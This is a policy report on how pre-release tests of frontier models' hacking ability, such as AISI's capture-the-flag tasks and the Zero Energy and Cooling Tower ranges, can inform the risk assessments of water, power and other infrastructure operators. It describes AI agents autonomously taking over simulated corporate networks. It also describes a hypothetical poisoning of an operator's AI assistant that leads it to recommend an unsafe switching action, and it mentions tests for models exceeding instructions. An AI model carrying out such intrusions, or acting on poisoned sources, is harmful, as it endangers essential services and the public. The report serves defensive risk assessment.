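# Using Pre-Deployment AI Model Tests in the Risk Management of Private Critical Infrastructure Operators

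## Infrastructure operators and model testing: the background

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model, or an early version of it, before general release. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for weak safeguards and unwanted behaviour. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is fit to release and what protections it needs.

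The results may also matter to companies that don't build AI, including the operators of power grids, waterworks, banks, hospitals, railways and telephone networks. Someone may use a new model to attack these services, and the operators are starting to use such models too. However, operators have to manage the risk to a particular plant or network, and a test report describes only the model.

### Who owns the infrastructure, and who loses when it fails

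Governments call the most important of these services critical national infrastructure (CNI), or just critical infrastructure in the United States. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on physical and personnel security, gives the official UK definition on its *Contact Us* page. It covers assets, systems and networks, and the workers who run them, if their loss or compromise could do major damage to essential services or significantly affect national security, defence or the functioning of the state. The US definition is similar and comes from a 2001 act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health and safety.

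Each government then divides the field into sectors. The UK names 14 and the US 16, a list that the State of Maine sets out in full. Twelve appear in both countries under much the same names: chemicals, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, nuclear, transport and water. The UK adds data centres and space. The US adds commercial facilities, critical manufacturing, dams and information technology. (NPSA's page gives the UK total as 13 and then lists 14. Ministers brought in data infrastructure as a sub-sector of Communications, according to the UK Parliament's *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), which may explain the odd count.)

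Private companies own much of this infrastructure. In the US, they own more than 80 percent of energy infrastructure, according to the National Security Archive's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which cites the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that coordinates protection across the sectors. The New Statesman notes that private firms also own or operate most infrastructure in the UK, and that the French-owned company EDF runs most of the country's civil nuclear sites.

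Ownership matters because the company that pays for protection collects only part of the benefit. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) makes this argument in its impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Economists call this an externality, because customers and third parties bear costs that don't appear in the victim's accounts. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a pathology laboratory that supplies the National Health Service, with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Hospitals postponed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and elective procedures, and the health service urgently appealed for blood donors. The Record's *British government unveils long-awaited landmark cybersecurity bill* links the attack to at least one death. It also reports an official estimate that a cyberattack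 on critical national infrastructure could temporarily add over £30 billion to government borrowing.

DSIT lists imperfect information as a separate failure, because businesses do not fully know the risks they run. In a 2025 survey, 72% of UK businesses called cyber security a high priority, but only 49% had done anything in the previous year to identify their cyber risks. The survey covers businesses in general, and a water company with a cyber regulator probably does better. Findings from model tests could help with missing information but not with the externality, since a company can fully understand a threat and still spend less on it than the public would want.

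### Office computers and plant computers

A water company keeps its billing, email and customer records on information technology (IT), as any business does. Its treatment works depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. *Drinking Water 2025*, a report from the Drinking Water Inspectorate, the regulator for England and Wales, lists what OT controls at a treatment works: the pumps that move water, the pumps that dose it with chemicals, the valves, and the systems that shut the process down when water quality goes wrong. Sensors send readings to a supervisory control system, usually called SCADA, which can adjust pumps and valves automatically, on site or remotely. Staff watch and intervene through screens. An intruder in the SCADA system might change what goes into the water, whereas one in the billing system can steal data or stop invoices.

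The cyberattacks that British water companies have reported so far hit their office IT. The Record's *Hackers are attacking Britain's drinking water suppliers* counted five in under two years, all of which affected the organisations but not the safety of the water. Trouble in IT can still stop a physical service without touching its controllers. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, the operator of the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, halted the pipeline to contain ransomware in its IT, and as NCSC Ireland's *Securing Operational Technology* recounts, shortages and panic-buying followed. Intrusions into OT have also become more likely, because operators have connected these once isolated, proprietary systems to corporate networks and moved them onto standard computers and protocols.

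Security flaws are much harder to fix in OT than in IT, according to *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), written for the US standards agency NIST. An office can install a security update overnight and restart its machines. At a treatment works, the equipment vendor and then the operator must test the update, and an outage must be scheduled days or weeks ahead because the process runs continuously. The system may then need revalidation. OT equipment also often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT, so it can outlive the vendor's support for its operating system and stop receiving updates. In *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners warn that such obsolete products expose operators to severe incidents, even from low-skilled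 attackers.

Testing a live plant is also difficult. NCSC Ireland cautions that tools that scan a network for weaknesses may affect OT devices. Many controllers lack the memory to run added security software, and a vendor may withdraw support from a customer who installs it without approval. An operator that learns of a more capable attack tool may therefore have to wait weeks before it can look for weaknesses and patch them, if it can do so at all. It then has to rely on other measures, such as separating networks and restricting who can connect.

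### Who tests models, and what they test

Developers do most of the testing. By December 2025, twelve developers had published policies on severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would call for stronger protections. Nine also specify when or how often testing must happen, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. Help with cyberattacks is among the dangers the policies cover most often, and METR's example is attacks on critical infrastructure.

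Two government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to DSIT, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to NIST. Both started as "AI safety institutes" and took their present names in 2025. Independent evaluators include METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research. Outside testers generally need the developer's cooperation, because the developer holds the unreleased model.

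Their tests fall into three kinds, and an operator who mixes them up will misread the results.

A *capability test* measures what a model can do at its best, often with its safeguards switched off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common designs in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The cheapest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model supplies one skill whose absence experts think holds attackers back. A threat simulation runs a substantial part of an attack from end to end. In the Forum's worked examples, which are biological, novices attempt a core sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model, and testers measure the difference in success. The cyber equivalent usually takes place on a cyber range, a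 simulated network in which testers can score an attack.

A *safeguard test* measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. Testers act as attackers and try to get forbidden help from the version of the model that customers will use.

A *behaviour test* examines what a model tends to do unprompted, such as whether it exceeds its instructions during an ordinary task. This differs from testing for an ability. The Forum notes that some developers check whether a model can deceive people or undermine their control, but a model with that ability might seldom use it. The Forum's report covers neither safeguard testing nor whether a model's aims match its developer's, so an operator who reads only about capability assessments misses a good part of the subject.

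### Two routes to harm

A model can endanger an essential service in two ways. In the attack route, someone uses the model against the operator, for example to find flaws in its systems or to write convincing fraudulent emails to its staff. This can happen even if the operator uses no AI. In the reliance route, the operator builds the model into its own work and the model fails.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, compare infrastructure operators' reliance on AI to utilities' move onto the internet in the 1990s, which exposed them to cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. They write that a model that fails at a bank might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, while one that fails in a utility's control system might cut off power or water. A bank's payment systems can also fail, but the example shows why the same error rate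 could be tolerable in one place and not in another. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries issued joint guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The dangers it lists include process models that drift over time until they no longer match the plant, and the bypassing of safety processes.

An attacker can also work through the operator's own model. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical electricity company that buys an AI assistant to sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and vendors' notices. An adversary tampers with one of these sources, without having to break into a controller, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action.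 The engineer on duty, tired and short of time, accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. The change strains neighbouring systems, and other automated tools reuse the same bad information. This attack belongs with the reliance route because the harm depends on the company's trust in its assistant.

The three kinds of test bear on the two routes unequally.

| Kind of test | Attack route | Reliance route |
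|---|---|---|
| Capability | Indicates what an attacker could do with the model's help | Indicates little, unless the test tasks resemble the operator's own work |
| Safeguard | Indicates how much of that help an attacker can get from the released version | Indicates whether outsiders could turn the operator's model to misuse |
| Behaviour | Bears on it only slightly, since the attacker chooses the goal | Indicates whether the model tends to exceed its instructions or take unsafe shortcuts |

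Safeguard results hold only while the safeguards stay in place. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief copies them, an attacker can remove the model's refusals and run it where the developer can't monitor it. Capability results then better indicate the threat the operator faces.

Capability tests leave a gap for operators that rely on AI models. Developers design these tests around severe misuse, so a high score for breaking into networks is almost no indication of whether a model can advise on chemical dosing at a waterworks.

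### The terms of a risk assessment

Operators already have a way of thinking about such dangers, and a test result has to fit into it somewhere. Risk assessments vary in form, but most use four terms. The *threat* is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including an attacker's intentions and abilities. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that the threat could exploit. The *consequence* is the damage that would follow, and *likelihood* is the chance of its happening at all. In the simplest arithmetic version:

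risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × consequence

The likelihood is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Many operators use bands such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers, but the reasoning is the same. For the reliance route, an "attempt" is an error by the model, and it "succeeds" if no person or safety system catches it in time.

Of these terms, threat is the most natural one for a model test to inform. According to the Drinking Water Inspectorate, water companies in England and Wales already map their resilience against the capability of different attackers, so they could use a finding that a new model makes weak attackers stronger. Vulnerability is harder to assess this way. A model that finds flaws in widely used software may have found some in the operator's own systems, but no test of the model can show whether a controller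 at a particular works is exposed to the internet. Likelihood depends partly on whether anybody wants to attack, which a capability score does not measure.

A model test provides almost no information about the consequences of an infrastructure failure, which even governments find difficult to estimate. When the US Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate critical assets, several replied that they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a failure, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NCSC advises operators deciding which OT systems to secure first to consider what the device does for the operation, whether fail-safe or backup systems exist, how long and costly the change would be, and how active attackers are. A model test might help to answer only the question about attackers, and the operator has to answer the others from knowledge of its own plant.

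## How models' hacking ability is tested before release

AISI often has an unreleased model for only a short time before it must report on the risks. This was one reason it invested early in tests that a computer can run and mark, according to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025). AISI started with single hacking puzzles and has moved on to simulated company networks, partly because models kept solving the easier tests.

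These tests measure what a model can do when working alone as an agent. A program called a scaffold lets the model issue commands, read the results and choose its next step. The run ends when the model reaches its goal or uses up its allotted tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes.

### Hacking puzzles

The basic test is the capture-the-flag challenge, which security specialists also play competitively. Testers set up a deliberately vulnerable server and hide a string of characters, the "flag", on it. The model has to reach the string and return it, and a program checks for a match. This makes marking easy and hard to dispute. The scoring is also crude, because a model that fails at the last step gets the same zero as one that made no progress. According to Ghanem, AISI also reviews the logs of each run, sometimes with automatic graders, to see how far the model got.

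Puzzles from public hacking competitions let testers compare a model with people, since hundreds may have tried the same puzzle. But players also post their solutions online, and a model may have seen them in training. AISI has therefore commissioned new puzzles and asked human experts to attempt them. By spring 2026 it had 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The apprentice level corresponds to less than a year's experience, and AISI says expert tasks typically need ten years or more.

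No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In AISI's next evaluation, according to Digital Watch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. AISI may have used a different selection of expert tasks the second time, but either way, a gap of a few points between two models means very little.

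Puzzles leave out most of what makes a real intrusion difficult. Ghanem pointed out that they mostly run on Linux servers, while corporate networks also run Windows. A puzzle has at most a handful of machines, all visible to one another, with few false leads and hardly any dull exploratory work. It seldom includes monitoring, although Ghanem said the ability to avoid being caught is probably the first thing he would want to check. A high score therefore shows that a model has certain skills, but not that it can combine them against an organisation.

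Puzzles also become less informative as they age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark built on software vulnerabilities, but only 39% on a version that used vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The recent flaws may have been harder, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone, but the lower score is probably the better guide to how the model would handle a newly discovered flaw.

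### Time horizons

A percentage score depends on which puzzles are in the set, so it is a poor way to track progress over years. AISI therefore also converts its results into a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a set reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses a reliability of 80%. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate assumes that the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and that the model may use 2.5 million tokens on each.

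The horizon does not measure how long the model takes. GPT-5.5 solved one 12-hour puzzle in about ten minutes, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second, so a 16-minute horizon would reach about 45 minutes or 94 minutes. AISI stresses that its curve describes past results and is not a forecast.

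Leaving out any single model changes the estimated doubling time only slightly, from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0. METR's separate results for software engineering, a broader but related skill, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months when AISI made the comparison. The human timings are less reliable because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, used experts' guesses for the rest, and has few timings for the longest tasks.

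AISI could then no longer use the suite to tell the best models apart. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend, but AISI could not tell how far above, because a test cannot measure the horizon of a model that completes every task. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

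AISI limited the budget to 2.5 million tokens because success rates without that limit are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The published horizons are therefore deliberately low and don't show the longest job a model could do for an attacker. The doubling time is more useful to an operator because it indicates how quickly an assessment of attackers' abilities goes out of date.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

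An intruder in a real company has to move from one machine to the next, often through barriers between parts of the network, and remember what each machine revealed. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do this. According to Ghanem, they differ from puzzles in that they resemble the systems testers care about, have a realistic layout, and let testers score effects other than finding a hidden string.

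*RangeFactory* (2026) found that frontier models were substantially better at the early compromise of a network than at sustaining that compromise from one segment to the next. The paper tested the models on 1,148 ranges, which are larger networks that its system builds automatically by joining single-vulnerability environments. The ranges were built from 287 different attack chains.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of roughly 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The steps are grouped into nine milestones so that testers can give credit for partial progress (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in time-horizon tests.

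In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as having seven steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI cautioned that the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The failure therefore gave water and power companies very weak evidence about the model's ability to attack plant equipment.

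AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. In results published in May, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than Digital Watch had reported from AISI's earlier evaluation. Both checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the name "Claude Mythos Preview", so an operator who recorded the April result under that name alone would have had the wrong figure by May. Operators therefore need to record the checkpoint and date with each test result.

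Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. The networks were small, the attacker already had a foothold, and AISI had planted a weak path for it to find. No one was defending the networks, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

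Undefended ranges, like the puzzles, become too easy as models improve. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time across a set of static ranges. The paper proposes adding AI defenders that monitor and strengthen the network and respond to the intruder during the attack. The defenders would improve along with the attackers, which should keep the test difficult for longer. But the score would be harder to interpret, because it would depend on the defender as well as the attacker.

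### Zero Energy

AISI next built Zero Energy, a range with better security. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

The main change was that AISI planted no route for the attacker, as its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains. A failure therefore no longer shows that the model missed a way in, because the network may have been secure. A success is more impressive, because the model has found a way in that the designers didn't intend.

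*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated security software on individual machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login. AISI gave them the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section's Windows computers, with no further guidance.

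AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026 and published the results on 1 December. The model solved the range in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

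Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X that AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the systems they encountered, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

The result also bears on OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which OpenAI reserves for two kinds of ability. One is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The other is devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is much closer to the second. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level, but a test on a single simulated network can't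 establish the first ability, which concerns many real systems.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on pre-release testing by Irregular, a company that evaluates frontier models, reached a more cautious judgement. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." AISI also called Zero Energy hardened, yet GPT-6 Astra beat it every time. Both findings could be right, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had some gaps in its defences. An operator reading such a report should check which defences the targets had and compare them with its own.

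### What a larger budget reveals

A model that runs out of tokens fails the test, even if it was making progress. AISI reports that success on its narrow cyber tasks rose steadily with the token budget, and that models solved around 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. Some of these tasks needed 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded them all as beyond the model's ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

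Extra tokens help agents with hacking. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's research, they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On a benchmark of medical questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the standard token budget. The same research found that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. A fixed token limit therefore restricts agents most on long tasks, which most resemble a real intrusion.

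The tokens allowed under these limits cost little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that rate, the time-horizon limit of 2.5 million tokens costs less than $6, and the 100 million allowed on The Last Ones cost about $230. Prices vary by model, but a criminal group hoping for a ransom could easily outspend the testers. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results were still improving at 100 million tokens and expected them to keep improving with more.

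### Which limits flatter the models

The lack of human defenders probably inflates range scores more than anything else. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security operations centre (the team that watches a network for intruders), and neither people nor AI responded to the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra could work for 15 hours without anyone shutting it out. A competent team on duty at a company would have many chances to notice an attack in that time. Irregular's results suggest that this matters, because they show hardly any improvement in evading detection, a skill that the ranges barely test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's isolated network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model.

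The attacker's starting position also made the tests easier. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both began after the initial break-in. Zero Energy was meant to be harder, but a misconfigured router let the model reach protected internal services without first compromising the outward-facing machines, so the result is weaker evidence that a model could get through a well-maintained outer defence.

Two of Zero Energy's other weaknesses were side effects, one of running it as a simulation and the other of its age. AISI switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in its virtual machines. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, which makes the range easier to attack than a network whose owner patches promptly. This difference matters less for plant systems, which operators patch slowly anyway.

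AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the released product. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to get around the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result with safeguards off is still the relevant one for stolen or openly published models.

A model can reach the goal of a range without completing the steps that would cause harm. Zero Energy ended when the model obtained an administrator's credential. A real attacker would still have to steal something valuable or disrupt a service, and might be caught while doing so.

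### Which limits hide ability

Token limits and simple scaffolds make scores too low. AISI said that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the Zero Energy results. Human steering may matter most to an operator, because real attackers will not necessarily leave a model to work alone. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It has other methods for this, including sessions described by Ghanem in which a specialist works through a hard task with a model and gives it hints. These sessions produce a qualitative judgement rather than a success rate.

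Unlike most workplaces, Zero Energy also had no real users to fall for fraudulent emails and none of the forgotten old equipment that builds up in a large organisation. Attackers can exploit both, so some real networks might be easier for a model to attack than the range.

The ranges' small size could raise or lower the score. A small network is quicker to explore, but a large one has more mistakes to exploit. Zero Energy also ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI called unusual. Most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins and security, and the test provides little evidence about whether those services would make the attack easier or harder.

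The net effect of these errors depends on how well a company is defended. The range scores probably overstate a model's chances against a company with round-the-clock monitoring and prompt patching. They may be roughly accurate, or even too low, for a company with old equipment and no overnight monitoring.

### What ten attempts can establish

Even if a range matched an operator's network exactly, ten attempts would leave much uncertainty about how often a model succeeds. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that are compatible with the result. A common method for small samples is the Wilson interval:

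(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 3 successes in 10, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width when a model always succeeds or always fails, even though the true success rate is still uncertain after ten attempts.

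| Model and range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April: The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint: The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint: Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5, May: The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra: Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

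The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of greater ability, because the intervals overlap widely. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but these figures can't establish by how much.

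A run of failures is even easier to misread, because a model that fails every attempt may still be able to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, but a model with a true success rate of 26% would also fail ten times in a row about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Testers would need 59 straight failures to rule out a success rate of 5% with the same confidence.

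Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 30% chance per attempt becomes about 83% over five attempts. Applying the formula to the ends of the interval for 3 in 10 gives a range of 44% to 99% for five attempts.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is reasonable on a range that testers reset after each run but less so against a real company. If a model fails because it lacks a particular skill, it may fail the same way every time. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders, who then fix the weakness. The 83% is therefore a better estimate for an undetected attacker than for one who sets off an alarm on the first try.

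The perfect scores on Zero Energy leave less doubt about the models' success rate on that network. But all 23 successful runs attacked the same network, with the same misconfigured router, so they count as a single case when estimating how the models would do on networks in general. Only tests on other networks would add to that evidence. Automatic construction, as in *RangeFactory*, can produce hundreds of networks, though Ghanem warned that generated networks tend to lose the coherence of a real one, where a document on one machine may contain clues to the layout of another.

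## How test findings reach infrastructure operators

When a test ends, the testers know far more than any operator will. They have the logs of every run and know which techniques the model tried and where it got stuck. An operator may later receive a published report, a warning to install a patch, or access to the model itself. Which of these it gets, and how soon, depends largely on its size, country and the companies it already does business with.

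### Published results and official advice

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes its tests and safeguards. AISI also publishes reports on some of the models it examines. These documents are public, but they describe how a model performed on test tasks, and an operator such as a water company needs to know how to respond. In the UK, the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, does most of the work of turning these results into advice. It had already worked with AISI on advice of this kind, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced their joint post on using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate the response to an attack.

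The public channel worked quickly for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, 18 days after it finished testing the model, and the NCSC responded the same day with Peter Haigh's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC was well placed to respond because it had helped to review the range's design. Operators did not have this advantage, and OpenAI had already released the model by the time they could read AISI's results.

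KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the NCSC's advice in detail. The top priority was the edge of the network, the systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. Organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be there and move many of the other systems behind a login service or a company VPN. They should continuously monitor what remains and patch it "within hours (rather than days)". The next priority was old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Organisations should replace or remove these, and until then assume that an intruder may already have got in. For the rest of the network, the NCSC advised organisations to use passkeys or multi-factor authentication, keep tested backups, rehearse incident response and remove unsupported software.

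The NCSC acknowledged that none of this was new. The test result mainly made it more urgent. The NCSC said that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was now likely to be out of date, and that organisations might need to reconsider risks they had accepted. This is practical advice for operators because it specifies which document to review.

The NCSC's instruction to patch within hours is for systems that face the internet. It suits a bank's web servers better than a water treatment works, where updates can take weeks and plant controllers shouldn't face the internet. For a water company, the advice on old equipment is probably more useful than the rest, because it covers what to do when patching is impossible.

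The NCSC also warned that Zero Energy was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks. It was most concerned about those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic security, or its own more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks. The test can't support that last judgement, because nobody was monitoring the range, and AISI said its results don't show whether a model could avoid detection. The NCSC must have drawn on other knowledge, which is a benefit of having an intelligence agency interpret a test, although operators can't check its reasoning.

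The post also gave operators a rough deadline. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC cited AISI's reporting that openly published models trail the best ones by four to six months, and concluded that they would probably reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Four to six months from November 2026 is March to May 2027, sooner than many operators could replace a control system.

Warnings aimed at infrastructure have been less precise. In November the NCSC warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could uncover, and called for urgent investment. This might help a board set a budget, but an engineer would get more from the December advice, even though AISI's test involved no plant equipment.

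### Early access for the US government

President Trump created a more secretive US channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The process begins with a classified benchmark that tests a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't mention sharing them with operators.

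A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these companies together. One purpose of giving them early access is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. They may get the model well before its general release, but the order sets no minimum head start and doesn't entitle them to see the government's test results. Operators outside the group have to wait for the general release.

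The scheme is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, though Congress could still pass a law requiring them. The government has also used stronger measures. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. An operator that plans its security work around early access could lose that access in the same way.

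According to the Congressional Research Service, the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the government access to models before release, but they left out other developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

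Agencies had until 1 August to draw up the framework. A White House official said they had finished on time and were discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework provides for voluntary tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks before wide release. Few other details are public, so the order remains the best guide to its contents. The order does not specify how a company becomes a trusted partner, how long partners have exclusive access to the model or what information comes with it, all of which operators would want to know.

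### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse could reach operators that never become trusted partners. It is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, such as two companies using AI models to find flaws in the same widely used router software. It is also meant to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide how urgent they are, and coordinate the repair and distribution of patches. Instead of learning the model's score, an operator would learn that a product it owns needs attention, which is easier to act on.

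The White House launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Its stated purpose is to give defenders in government and the private sector "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information" (S&P Global, 2026). According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work and does not direct companies to fix flaws. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes.

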